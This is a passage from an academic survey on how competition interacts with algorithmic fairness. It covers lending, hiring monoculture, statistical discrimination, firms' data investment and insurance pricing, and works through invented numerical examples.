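The gap in average value is $|k-2|$ times the original gap. It is zero at $k = 2$, because only the number of offers matters and both groups have the same number. When $k > 2$, the group with the shared classifier does better instead.

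For most loans, $k$ is probably between 1 and 2, since the first offer already lets someone buy a house. A value above 2 would mean that the second offer adds more than the first. This might happen in a job market if a candidate can use two offers to negotiate a much higher salary. Dwork and Ilvento mention this use of a second job offer but argue that the main question is whether a person gets a job at all.

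### When correcting each lender makes the market less fair

Two unfair lenders can also make a fair market if their unfairness cancels out, and correcting both then makes the market unfair. Gradwohl and colleagues construct such cases. The invented numbers below illustrate one way this can happen.

Suppose both lenders share a classifier for group A that rejects 9% of deserving borrowers. For group B, they use independent classifiers that each reject 30% of deserving borrowers. Each lender violates equal opportunity. But the share of deserving borrowers in group B that both lenders reject is 30% of 30%, or 9%, the same as in group A, so the market satisfies equal opportunity under competition.

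Each lender now corrects its own model. If they lower their cutoffs for group B until they reject only 9% of its deserving borrowers, less than 1% of that group goes without an offer, compared with 9% of group A. The gap of about 8 points now favours group B, though nobody is worse off. The lenders could instead meet the criterion by raising their cutoffs for group A until they reject 30% there. That leaves 30% of group A without an offer, compared with 9% of group B, a gap of 21 points. Both corrections make each lender fair and the market less fair, but only the second takes loans away from people who would have repaid them.

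A correction can also change the correlation itself, a mechanism that Gradwohl and colleagues emphasize. When a lender lowers a cutoff, it may newly approve people the other lender already approves, or people nobody else would have approved. In the first case, the lender's own false-negative rate improves, but the number of people with no offer doesn't fall.

### Tests on Lending Club loans

Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often correction backfires with real data, using loan records from Lending Club, an American online lending platform. They trained competing classifiers to predict repayment, corrected each one to satisfy equal opportunity, and compared the market-level gap before and after.

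Gradwohl and colleagues found that the correction often widened the gap and, when it did, often by a large factor. A large factor may still mean few people, because a gap that starts near zero can multiply several times and remain small. A later version of their paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, includes many more experiments that support these findings. They also found the same problems when each lender aimed for demographic parity or equalized odds.

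These results show that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, but they are not an argument against correcting individual lenders. The first correction in the invented case shows that the gap can widen without anyone losing a loan. Two real lenders might differ more than two models trained on one platform's records, or less if they bought the same credit score. The tests also hold the population fixed, so a borrower who gets a loan under the corrected policy has no effect on the next round of lending.

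Gradwohl and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the market as a whole and that regulators consider correlation and overlap. To calculate $\rho_a$, an auditor would need both lenders' decisions about the same people, matched to each person's later repayments.

### Competition from an unrelated business

A firm can also lose people to a business that sells something different. Dwork and Ilvento study this in online advertising, where one advertiser has a job to fill, another sells household goods, and each page has space for one advertisement.

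Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A household-goods company bids for the woman 60% of the time and for the man 20%, because she is more likely to buy. Whenever both bid, the company outbids the employer. The woman sees the job advertisement 20% of the time and the man 40%, even though the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for choosing between two bids does not solve this problem in general. For any two tasks of this kind, there are advertisers that are each fair alone but unfair together under every such rule.

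The platform can avoid the problem by picking one advertiser at random before looking at who the user is, and letting only that advertiser decide. If each is equally likely to be picked, the man and the woman both see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But the space is empty more often, because the other advertiser can't fill it when the chosen one declines. In this example, the woman would see some advertisement 55% of the time instead of 80%.

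The employer might try to correct the imbalance by bidding more for women. Suppose the household-goods company bids high only for new mothers. The employer's extra bids then reach more women without children, so women can see job advertisements as often as men on average while new mothers still see almost none. A check by sex would miss this gap. A check by parental status would find it, but the employer may not have that information, and in some places the law may not allow the employer to collect it.

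### Algorithmic monoculture and the quality of hiring

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms use the same or similar algorithms, is an extreme form of the correlation in Gradwohl and colleagues' model. Most of the theory on monoculture is about whether firms choose good candidates and doesn't divide the candidates into groups.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can hire worse people on average by adopting a more accurate algorithm. In their model, each firm has one job to fill and ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

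In an invented example of this effect, two firms hire from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer. A human evaluator ranks the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in a random order, and the two firms' evaluators make mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise puts them in a random order, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the expected value of the person a firm hires.

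| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.271 | 1.262 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.295 | 1.265 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose it and each expects 1.265, although each would expect 1.271 if both kept their human evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second from a shared ranking gets the second choice, so it would do better on average with an independent ranking of the same accuracy. Second, a firm must be better off when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

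The last step of the proof is to raise the algorithm's accuracy from the human level until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using a human evaluator would do better if its rival went back to one too. Both firms would therefore do better if they both used human evaluators than if they both used the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, which is enough to make both firms strictly prefer to use it.

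The loss in the invented case is only about half a percent, but it can be much larger. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) find that when any number of firms choose freely among any number of private and shared rankings, the total value of the people hired is always at least half of the best achievable. In some cases, the loss comes arbitrarily close to half.

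The argument compares the total value of firms' hires in equilibrium with the total under the best possible arrangement. Some people hired under the best arrangement would, in equilibrium, already have gone to a firm that chose earlier. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium must also reach half, because it has hired them too. Otherwise, most of the value lies in people who would still be available, and each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, the firms must already get at least that much.

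The guarantee assumes that, for any two candidates, each ranking is more likely than not to put the better one first. An algorithm that usually ranks a weaker man above a stronger woman violates this assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as violations get worse, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large if violations are unlimited. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the biased rankings that fairness researchers worry about most. It also covers only the quality of the people hired, so it does not rule out large losses for one group of candidates.

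### Many firms and many applicants

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the analysis to a large market in which applicants also have preferences and can choose among offers. Each applicant has a true value $v$, which the firms estimate with some error. Under monoculture all firms share one estimate. In the alternative, polyculture, each of the $m$ firms makes its own independent estimate. The firms have a fixed total number of places, fewer than the number of applicants, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills them. An applicant then gets a place with probability

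$$\Pr(v + X > P_{\text{mono}}) \quad\text{or}\quad \Pr(v + \max(X_1,\dots,X_m) > P_{\text{poly}})$$

where the $X$s are errors and the two $P$s are the cutoffs. Under polyculture a person needs only one firm to give a high enough score.

Peng and Garg prove that, under polyculture, the market comes to select only the best applicants as the number of firms grows, even if each firm's estimates are poor, as long as very large errors are rare enough. One large error can give a weak applicant a high score, but with many firms, everyone gets a lucky score somewhere. Everyone's best error is then about the same size, so the people with the highest best scores are those with the highest true values. Under monoculture, the mistakes remain however many firms there are. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a later result by Peng and Garg reverses the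 finding for polyculture when very large errors are common, so that in the limit it selects people at random.

Applicants may still prefer monoculture, because anyone whose shared score is above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they want most. Under polyculture, a successful applicant often has to settle for a lower choice. For a strong applicant, monoculture raises both the chance of getting their favourite job and the chance of getting no job.

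Sending more applications improves a person's chance of a place under polyculture, because each one is another chance at a high score, but not under monoculture, where every firm sees the same score. Peng and Garg note that American college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. So independent evaluation can favour people who can afford to apply widely, which is the same problem as unequal access to lenders.

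Firms' errors are rarely independent. Hedden and Raghavan note that human recruiters share prejudices, such as a bias against foreign accents, and that algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Both reduce the advantage of polyculture. A shared algorithm could also combine many separate assessments into one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates selected the best candidates. Polyculture did almost as well, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did noticeably worse. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether firms could build such a combined system, since someone would have to pay for all the assessments.

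If every firm used the combined algorithm for every applicant, the correlation would be 1 in both groups. By Gradwohl and colleagues' formula, the market would then satisfy equal opportunity under competition whenever the algorithm satisfied ordinary equal opportunity.

### When the number of places is fixed

A common objection to monoculture is that it increases systemic rejection, in which every firm rejects the same person. The calculation with two lenders seems to confirm this, because a shared classifier left 20% of deserving borrowers without an offer, compared with 4% for independent classifiers. Researchers have also measured how often systemic rejection happens in deployed systems.

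Peng and Garg, and more recently Hedden and Raghavan, reply that this can't happen if the number of places is fixed. With 100 applicants and 80 jobs, 20 people will be unemployed however the firms rank them, though monoculture changes which 20. If the firms switch from independent rankings to a shared one, the same people tend to get all the offers, and the firms then have to lower their cutoff to fill the remaining jobs.

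The objection holds for colleges with a set number of seats and for employers that will fill every vacancy. It doesn't apply to a firm with a fixed cutoff, such as a lender that approves everyone above its break-even point. Such lenders make more loans if independent decisions lead them to approve more people in total. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a fixed threshold produces more rejections under monoculture, but they see no reason to assume that polyculture in hiring creates jobs. They also mention an intermediate case in which firms with a shared ranking all pursue the same candidates, so some jobs go unfilled.

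Even when the number of places is fixed, groups may fare differently. Hedden and Raghavan consider whether monoculture is more likely than polyculture to leave a whole group without jobs, and conclude that the answer depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If one knows nothing about them, every set of people is equally likely to be left out under either system. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture can't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could by chance. In all these cases the firms' rankings are equally correlated for everyone, whereas the gap Gradwohl and colleagues describe arises when the rankings are more correlated for one group.

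To combine the two, suppose two employers have 80 jobs each and there are 100 deserving applicants in each group, all of whom apply to both. The employers use independent classifiers for group A and a shared one for group B, with equal false-negative rates as before. At a false-negative rate of 20%, 176 people would get at least one offer, but there are only 160 jobs. The employers therefore raise their cutoffs until each rejects about 31% of each group. About 91 people in group A and 69 in group B then get jobs, whereas 80 in each group would have if decisions were equally correlated for both. Total unemployment stays at 40 because the number of jobs is fixed, as the objection predicts, but the gap between the groups grows from 16 points to about 21. Unlike the extra loans in the lending example, group A's 11 extra jobs would otherwise have gone to people in group B.

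## Economic models of investment, skills and selectivity

The previous section's calculations held firms' accuracy and applicants' qualifications fixed. In practice, firms choose how much to spend on data, and workers choose whether to get training. Fairness rules and competition can both change whether these investments are worthwhile.

### Prejudiced employers in a competitive market

Gary Becker, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), treated an employer's prejudice as equivalent to losing money whenever it hires someone from a group it dislikes. Suppose 100 workers in group B each produce $20 worth of goods an hour. An unprejudiced employer has jobs for 60 of them. A second employer dislikes hiring them as much as losing $2 an hour, so it offers $18. A third would offer only $15. Sixty workers go to the first employer, 40 to the second and none to the third. The first employer doesn't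 have to pay more than $18, because that is the best its workers could get elsewhere. The $2 wage gap therefore depends on the less prejudiced employers who hire group B, and the third employer's stronger prejudice doesn't affect it.

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in the early 1970s that such a gap should not last. The unprejudiced employer pays $18 for work worth $20, so it earns an extra $120 an hour and can afford to expand. Once it has 100 jobs, nobody in group B needs the second employer and the wage can rise to $20. Competition should therefore remove the gap unless something stops unprejudiced firms from growing.

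Arrow offered another explanation for lasting discrimination, in which employers act on beliefs about a group and those beliefs come true. Competition does not put these employers at a disadvantage, because their beliefs are correct.

### Stereotypes that come true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a model of this. Employers want to promote only workers who have trained for a better job. They can't see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test and on their beliefs about the worker's group. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer, and a worker trains if

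$$\text{cost of training} \le \omega\,[\Pr(\text{promoted} \mid \text{trained}) - \Pr(\text{promoted} \mid \text{untrained})]$$

where $\omega$ is the value of a promotion. The two groups have the same training costs, and the test works equally well for both.

In a simple version of the model, a promotion is worth 0.7 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 2 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes people with unclear results only if at least 60% of them have trained.

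Suppose employers believe that 56% of group A and 49% of group B have trained. Then about 66% of workers with unclear results in group A are trained, compared with 59% in group B, so employers promote workers with unclear results only in group A. For a worker in group A, training raises the chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so 56% of the group trains. In group B, training raises the chance from 0% to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% trains. Employers' beliefs about both groups are therefore correct, even though the groups started out identical.

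No employer can break this pattern alone. If one began promoting people in group B with unclear results, it would lose money on them, and workers would not train more because they don't know which employer they will meet. An employer with no competitors could do better, since it could try a more generous standard and see whether more people trained. Coate and Loury do not model what happens when employers start with different beliefs, so they leave open whether competition might eventually remove mistaken beliefs.

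### When equal promotion rates help and when they backfire

Coate and Loury then require employers to promote the same share of each group, which amounts to demographic parity. Without this requirement, employers in the example promote about 65% of group A and 34% of group B. If group A makes up 95% of workers, employers lose the least by keeping group A's standard unchanged and promoting more of group B.

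Employers have to promote everyone in group B with an unclear result and about 14% of those who fail. Accepting unclear results increases the benefit of training from 70 to 80 percentage points, because trained workers get unclear results more often than untrained workers do. Promoting people who fail then reduces the benefit to 69 points. Slightly fewer people in group B train, so employers have to promote more of those who fail, and the share who train eventually falls to 44%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

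The same rule works with the numbers in the second column below, where a promotion is worth 0.55 and an employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one. Employers then have to promote only 9% of the people in group B who fail, so the benefit of training rises to 73 points.

| Share of workers who train | Rule backfires | Rule works |
|---|---|---|
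| Group A | 56% | 44% |
| Group B before the rule | 49% | 38.5% |
| Group B after one round | 48% | 40% |
| Group B eventually | 44% | 44% |

If the rule works, the government could later drop it, because employers would by then choose to treat the groups alike. If it backfires, group B's promotions would fall again as soon as the rule ended.

Coate and Loury show that the rule can also backfire in less simplified versions of the model. As a rough guide, they suggest that the rule will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is greatest. The patronizing outcome also requires group B to be a small minority, less than about 9% of workers in the first column. Even when employers come to believe the same about both groups, both can end up worse off if employers become pessimistic about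 group A instead of optimistic about group B.

A rule based on equal opportunity avoids the problem in this model. *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) assumes that the employer's beliefs come from a machine learning model, which a regulator can use to require equal promotion rates among qualified workers. In the example, employers promote everyone in group A who has trained, so they must do the same in group B. They can do this by promoting workers with unclear test results, and they have no reason to promote anyone who fails. The benefit of training becomes 80 points in both groups, and 56% of each group trains. This relies on the test working equally well for both groups. If it were noisier for group B, untrained workers in that group could still have a better chance of promotion than those in group A, and so less reason to train, even if promotion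 rates for trained workers were equal.

The patronizing outcome has less experimental support than the benign one, in which the stereotype disappears. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested both in a laboratory and easily reproduced most features of the benign outcome. When the model predicted a patronizing equilibrium, participants did not behave as predicted.

### A temporary rule for entry-level jobs

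Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, apply demographic parity at only one stage of a career. Workers first invest in skills, then enter a temporary labour market of entry-level jobs, and later move to a permanent one. Employers must hire the same share of each group for the temporary jobs but can choose whoever has performed best in the permanent market.

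The groups start out unequal because a group's past success affects how easily its next generation can acquire skills. Suppose 60% of a group's next generation will hold permanent jobs if more than 40% of the current generation do, and only 30% will otherwise. A group at 60% and a group at 30% could stay at those levels indefinitely, even if employers ignored group membership. If the entry-level rule raised the second group's share above 40% by giving more of its members experience, the group would then reach 60% without further help. If the government dropped the rule when the share was 38%, the group would fall back to 30%.

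Hu and Chen prove that the rule leads to an equal outcome. They also prove that, under certain labour market conditions, this outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than the unequal outcomes that arise from group-blind or discriminatory hiring. They assume that the groups have the same underlying abilities, that success for some members of a group makes it easier for later members to invest, and that permanent employers can see how people performed in their first jobs. The rule must also cover the whole entry-level market, since otherwise applicants and employers could avoid one another.

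The last stage of hiring in Hu and Chen's model explains much of the difference from Coate and Loury's pessimistic case. In Coate and Loury's model, parity applies to the promotion that workers train for, so a lower standard can weaken their reason to train. Hu and Chen apply parity to entry-level jobs, and the main reward comes later, from employers who still require good performance. An entry-level parity rule seems less likely to work if the first job is already the one people want, or if few entry-level workers move on.

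### Buying data for each group

Firms also invest, and one reason a model may work badly for a group is that better data on that group would not pay for itself. Elzayn and Fish model this in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets* (2019). The firm trains a separate model for each group and can always reduce its error by buying more data. Its profit from group $g$ is

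$$\mu_g(\alpha_g - \beta_g\varepsilon_g) - \varphi_g - \frac{\gamma_g}{\varepsilon_g^{\,q}}$$

where $\varepsilon_g$ is the error rate and $\mu_g$ the size of the group. The term in the first bracket is the share of the group that uses the service, which falls as errors increase. The firm pays a fixed cost $\varphi_g$ and a data cost that depends on $\gamma_g$, and $q$ describes how quickly extra data reduces errors. (The symbols are new here.) With no competitors, the firm does best by choosing

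$$\varepsilon_g = \left(\frac{q\,\gamma_g}{\mu_g\beta_g}\right)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}$$

A group therefore gets a worse model if it is small, if its data are expensive, or if its members tend to put up with mistakes.

Suppose group A has 400 potential customers and group B has 100. Reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ costs $1/\varepsilon$ for either group, so an error rate of 10% costs 10 and one of 5% costs 20. The share of each group that uses the service is $1-\varepsilon$, and each customer who uses it is worth 1. The firm chooses an error rate of 5% for group A and 10% for group B. It could afford to halve group B's error rate, but that would cost an extra 10 and gain five customers, worth 5 in total.

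### What a second firm changes

When a second firm enters, Elzayn and Fish assume that customers divide between the two firms in inverse proportion to the firms' error rates. If one firm has an error rate of 1% and the other 4%, the first gets 80% of the customers. Dong, Elzayn and colleagues (2019) support this rule in *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* by noting that a customer who switches firms after every mistake would spend 80% of the time with the first firm.

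If the two firms have the same costs, each chooses

$$\varepsilon_g = \left(\frac{4q\,\gamma_g}{\rho_g\,\mu_g}\right)^{\frac{1}{q}}$$

where $\rho_g$ is how strongly customers respond to a difference in errors (1 in the rule above). The exponent is now $1/q$ instead of $1/(q+1)$, so the size of a group matters more. In the example, the error rates fall to 1% for group A and 4% for group B. Group B now has four times as many errors as group A instead of twice as many.

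Elzayn and Fish compare the groups by this ratio, and by that measure competition makes inequality worse. But group B's error rate has fallen by more than half, and the difference between the groups has shrunk from five percentage points to three.

Competition can make a very small group worse off. If group B had only 10 customers, a single firm would buy enough data to reduce its error rate for the group to about 32%, but two competing firms could both end up buying none. The single firm buys data because dissatisfied customers would otherwise stop using the service. In the two-firm model, everyone uses one firm or the other, so if neither buys data, each still gets half of the group.

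The result depends on how customers choose. If they have some brand loyalty, each firm acts like a small monopolist and the inequality is the same as with one firm. If everyone moves to the firm with fewer errors, however small the difference, group size no longer matters, and the firms improve both models until customers don't notice the remaining errors. Elzayn and Fish consider this last case extremely unrealistic.

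Competition for data does not have to favour the larger firm, although retraining feedback might suggest that it would. Dong and colleagues model two firms that can each bid for the same new batch of data, and find that the gap between the firms narrows on average. Each firm may bid only to keep the data from the other, even though both would earn more if neither bid. The model doesn't divide customers into groups.

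### Rules about error rates

Elzayn and Fish consider two rules for a firm with no competitors. An equal-error rule limits the gap between the two groups' error rates. An absolute rule sets a maximum error rate for every group. The table applies both rules to the example, with the equal-error rule in its strictest form. The last row extends the example to two regulated firms, a case Elzayn and Fish do not study.

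| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, no rule | 5% | 10% | 440 |
| One firm, equal errors | 6.3% | 6.3% | 437 |
| One firm, maximum of 6.3% | 5% | 6.3% | 438 |
| Two firms, no rule | 1% | 4% | 125 each |
| Two firms, equal errors | 1.6% | 1.6% | 125 each |

Both rules help group B. With one firm, the equal-error rule makes the service worse for group A, because the firm complies partly by buying less data on that group. Elzayn and Fish prove that this loss has an upper limit, which in the example is an error rate of about 7.1%. The absolute rule never harms group A, and here it helps group B just as much at a slightly lower cost to the firm, but it leaves a gap between the groups.

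The equal-error rule's cost to the firm becomes negligible relative to profit as both groups grow. The cost remains when group B is tiny, because the firm still has to buy data on that group. With 10 people in group B instead of 100, the rule would cost the firm about 3% of its profit instead of 0.7%.

An absolute rule can also be too strict for the firm to stay profitable. In the example, a maximum below about 1% would make group B unprofitable to serve. A firm that could choose its customers might then drop the group, so the rule would need to include an obligation to serve everyone.

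In the example, the equal-error rule costs the two competing firms nothing, but only if both have to comply. They divide the same customers and spend the same total on data as they would without the rule, but they spend more of it on group B, and group A's error rate rises from 1% to 1.6%.

### A parity rule that reduces accuracy

Hardt and colleagues expected equal opportunity to encourage firms to build better models, since the firm bears the cost of its uncertainty about disadvantaged applicants. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) conclude in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that it discourages firms from doing so.

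In Fu and colleagues' model, a lender can pay to separate good applicants from bad ones more accurately. The same investment improves predictions for both groups, but accuracy rises faster for group A, perhaps because the lender has better records on it. Fu and colleagues also trained a model on 3,776 loan applications from Prosper, an online lending platform, and it predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women. This supports the assumption that accuracy differs between groups, but it doesn't test how firms would respond to a fairness rule.

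Fu and colleagues compare equal opportunity with equal treatment, which requires the lender to use one cutoff for everyone. With one cutoff, the lender approves a larger share of the good applicants in group A because it can identify them better. Equal opportunity requires a lower cutoff for group B. If the lender's accuracy stayed the same, more good applicants in group B would get loans, but so would more applicants who default. Each further investment would also widen the accuracy gap between the groups. Equal opportunity therefore reduces the return on investment, and the lender invests less. With a less accurate model, it can safely approve fewer people in both groups.

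Which effect is larger depends on how costly defaults are. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. The groups are the same size, and half of each would repay. A repaid loan earns the lender 1, and investment separates good applicants from bad ones 80% as fast in group B as in group A.

| Loss on a default | Good applicants approved under equal treatment (A / B) | Good applicants approved under equal opportunity (both groups) | Fall in investment effort |
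|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 74% / 64% | 68% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 63% / 56% | 48% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 40% / 37% | 22% | 36% |

In the first row, equal opportunity helps group B at group A's expense, as its supporters intend. In the other two rows, both groups lose. Equal opportunity also lowers the lender's profit and the share of approved borrowers in group B who repay. Fu and colleagues find the same pattern for any rule that lowers group B's cutoff relative to group A's.

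The disagreement with Elzayn and Fish comes largely from what the firm can buy. Their firm can buy data on group B alone, and an error rule gives it a reason to do so. Fu and colleagues' lender can only choose a general level of accuracy, and raising it widens the gap between the groups. If a real lender could close the gap by collecting better records on group B, equal opportunity might encourage it to do so, as Hardt and colleagues expected. Fu and colleagues argue that reducing the gap in accuracy is better than adjusting cutoffs.

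Fu and colleagues find that a stricter fairness rule also reduces investment when many identical lenders compete on interest rates until none makes a profit. But they compare the lenders' investment at a given interest rate, and a stricter rule might also change the rate that borrowers pay. They also do not show that group B receives fewer loans under competition. The harm to the protected group is therefore a result for a single lender, and it may or may not carry over to a competitive market.

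### Two universities and one test

Firms can also compete by being selective. *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions* (Bentley, Sen and Ziani, 2026) studies two universities that use the same test. The model shows that applicants can move abruptly when a policy changes slightly, but it has no groups and no fairness rule.

Students differ in academic ability and in "soft skills" such as communication. The test score is a weighted average of the two, plus noise. Each university gives the two its own weights and admits everyone whose expected quality, given the score, is high enough. If a university's weights differ from the test's, the score is a less accurate measure of the qualities it wants, so the university needs a higher cutoff to be confident in the students it admits.

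Anyone above the higher of the two cutoffs gets into both universities. Bentley and colleagues assume that most of these students choose the more selective university because it has more prestige. Suppose 1,000 students are above both cutoffs and 90% prefer the more selective university. The university with the slightly lower cutoff gets 100 of them, plus the few students who fall between the two cutoffs. If it raises its cutoff just above its rival's, it gets about 900. Raising the cutoff therefore increases both its enrolment and the average quality of its students.

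A small change to the test can have the same effect without either university changing its standards. Suppose the first university gives 90% of the weight to academic ability and the second weights both qualities equally. Each wants students in roughly the top 16% by its own measure, and the test has no noise. The first university needs the higher cutoff when the test gives academic ability 67% of the weight, but the second needs it when that weight is 68%. With 10,000 applicants, this change would reduce the first university's enrolment from about 1,300 to about 160.

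If every student admitted to both universities chose the more selective one, the average ability of the first university's students would also drop suddenly. Simulations in which students instead choose the university where they rank higher produce a sudden swap of students too.

The calculation takes the rival's cutoff as fixed, but the rival would have the same reason to raise its own. If both kept raising their cutoffs, more students could be left without a place at either university. The model also sets no limit on enrolment, while a real university with 500 places would have to turn most of the extra students away. Selectivity attracts people only where it brings prestige. Employers and colleges may benefit from it, but a borrower has little reason to prefer a lender that refuses more people.

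## Models of price competition in insurance and credit

Insurers and lenders decide what to charge as well as whom to accept. A fairness rule about prices often makes some customers pay more so that others can pay less, which gives those paying more a reason to look for a cheaper competitor.

### How a shared price drives away the cheaper group

Suppose two groups of equal size want insurance. People in the high-cost group claim 100 a year on average, and people in the low-cost group claim 60. An insurer that charges everyone 80 breaks even, because it gains an average of 20 on each low-cost customer and loses an average of 20 on each high-cost one. A rival then charges the high-cost group 100 and the low-cost group 60. The low-cost group moves to the rival, and the first insurer has to raise its price to 100 to cover the claims of its remaining customers.

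This is adverse selection. The first insurer still charges all its customers the same price, so it passes a firm-level fairness check, but the two groups pay 100 and 60, as they would if nobody had tried to be fair. A lender that charges safe and risky borrowers the same interest rate has the same problem when a rival offers the safe ones a lower rate.

If every insurer has to charge 80, the low-cost group can't switch to a cheaper one, so the rule holds unless these people would rather have no insurance. Suppose cover is worth 70 to each of them and 130 to each person in the high-cost group. At a price of 80, the low-cost group stops buying, and insurers again need to charge 100 to break even. The table shows each person's gain, which is the value of the cover minus the price.

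| | Low-cost group pays | High-cost group pays | Gain, low-cost group | Gain, high-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group pays its cost | 60 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| One price, cover voluntary | No cover | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| One price, cover compulsory | 80 | 80 | −10 | 50 |
| Smaller transfer between groups | 70 | 90 | 0 | 40 |

A voluntary rule fails once the people who pay more than they cost to insure can find an insurer that doesn't follow it, whereas a rule that binds every insurer fails only if those people would rather go without cover.

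### What keeps the cheaper group in

Many customers don't switch even when they could save money. If half of the low-cost group stayed with the first insurer out of habit, that insurer could break even at a price of about 87 instead of 100. Donahue and Barocas (2021) note in *Better Together?* that adverse selection has been a less serious threat in practice than in theory.

Compulsory insurance stops people from going uninsured. Risk & Insurance's *How the Insurance Industry Is Navigating the Complex Debate Over Fairness* gives the example of American car insurance. But people can still move to a cheaper insurer, so compulsion protects a shared price only if all insurers have to charge it. The low-cost group pays for this protection, and in the table its members would be better off with no insurance.

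Even when every insurer charges 80, each would still prefer low-cost customers and might advertise only where they live. A regulator can remove this incentive through risk equalisation, which collects 20 from insurers for each low-cost customer and pays them 20 for each high-cost customer. Every customer then costs an insurer 80. Money has to move between insurers because few have the same mix of customers as the market. An insurer with 150 low-cost and 50 high-cost customers would pay in 2,000 more than it received. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) similarly shows that whether surcharges and rebates cancel out depends on the population one uses.

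Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, mention Ireland's private health insurers, which charge the same price for a given plan regardless of the customer's health. They warn that fairness across such a market may suffer if risk equalisation fails.

### Solidarity and actuarial fairness

Two ideas of fairness conflict in these examples. Under actuarial fairness, each person pays their own expected cost, while under solidarity, people with different risks pay the same. Donahue and Barocas illustrate the case for solidarity with a driver who can afford only an old car, which an accident is more likely to write off. Charging this person more seems harsher than charging a reckless driver more, but actuarial fairness treats them alike.

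*Premium Justice*, a law review article, describes the dispute as one among egalitarians over whether to equalise what people pay for insurance or what they gain from it. Equal premiums make the gains less equal in the table above, where the groups gain 10 and 30 if each is charged its own cost, but −10 and 50 if everyone is charged 80. This argument counts only the gain from the policy and leaves out whether the high-cost group was poorer or sicker to begin with.

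A pricing rule can also limit differences in premiums without eliminating them. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) considers people who differ only in a sensitive characteristic such as sex, and requires the lowest premium among them to be at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the insurer in the example could break even by charging about 71 and 89. A low-cost customer would then save only 11 by moving to the rival. If this customer switches only to save more than 15, they would stay, but they would leave if the price were 80. An insurer acting alone can therefore offer some solidarity, but only as much as its customers' reluctance to switch allows.

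### When both groups gain from a shared pool

So far, insuring two groups together has cost exactly as much as insuring them separately. Donahue and Barocas show that solidarity is easier to sustain if a larger pool costs less per person. An insurer that collected only the expected value of its claims would run short about half the time, so they assume that it adds a safety margin. If each loss costs $V$, and the low-risk and high-risk groups have $n_L$ and $n_H$ members with loss probabilities $r_L$ and $r_H$, the insurer must collect

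$$V\left(n_L r_L + n_H r_H + b\sqrt{n_L r_L(1-r_L) + n_H r_H(1-r_H)}\right)$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the number of claims, and $b$ sets the size of the margin. With $b = 2$, the chance of a shortfall is about 2.3%. As the pool grows, the standard deviation grows more slowly than the number of members, so each person pays a smaller margin.

In their example, each group has 500 members and a loss costs $1,000. The low-risk group has a 2% chance of a loss, and the other group has a chance of either 2.5% or 4%. The last row of the table shows the largest subsidy that the low-risk group would accept, calculated with their formula.

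| | Low risk | High risk (2.5%) | Low risk | High risk (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pools | $32.52 | $38.96 | $32.52 | $57.53 |
| Shared pool, one price | $31.88 | $31.88 | $40.77 | $40.77 |
| Shared pool, proportional prices | $28.36 | $35.40 | $27.28 | $54.26 |
| Shared pool, largest subsidy | $32.52 | $31.24 | $32.52 | $49.02 |

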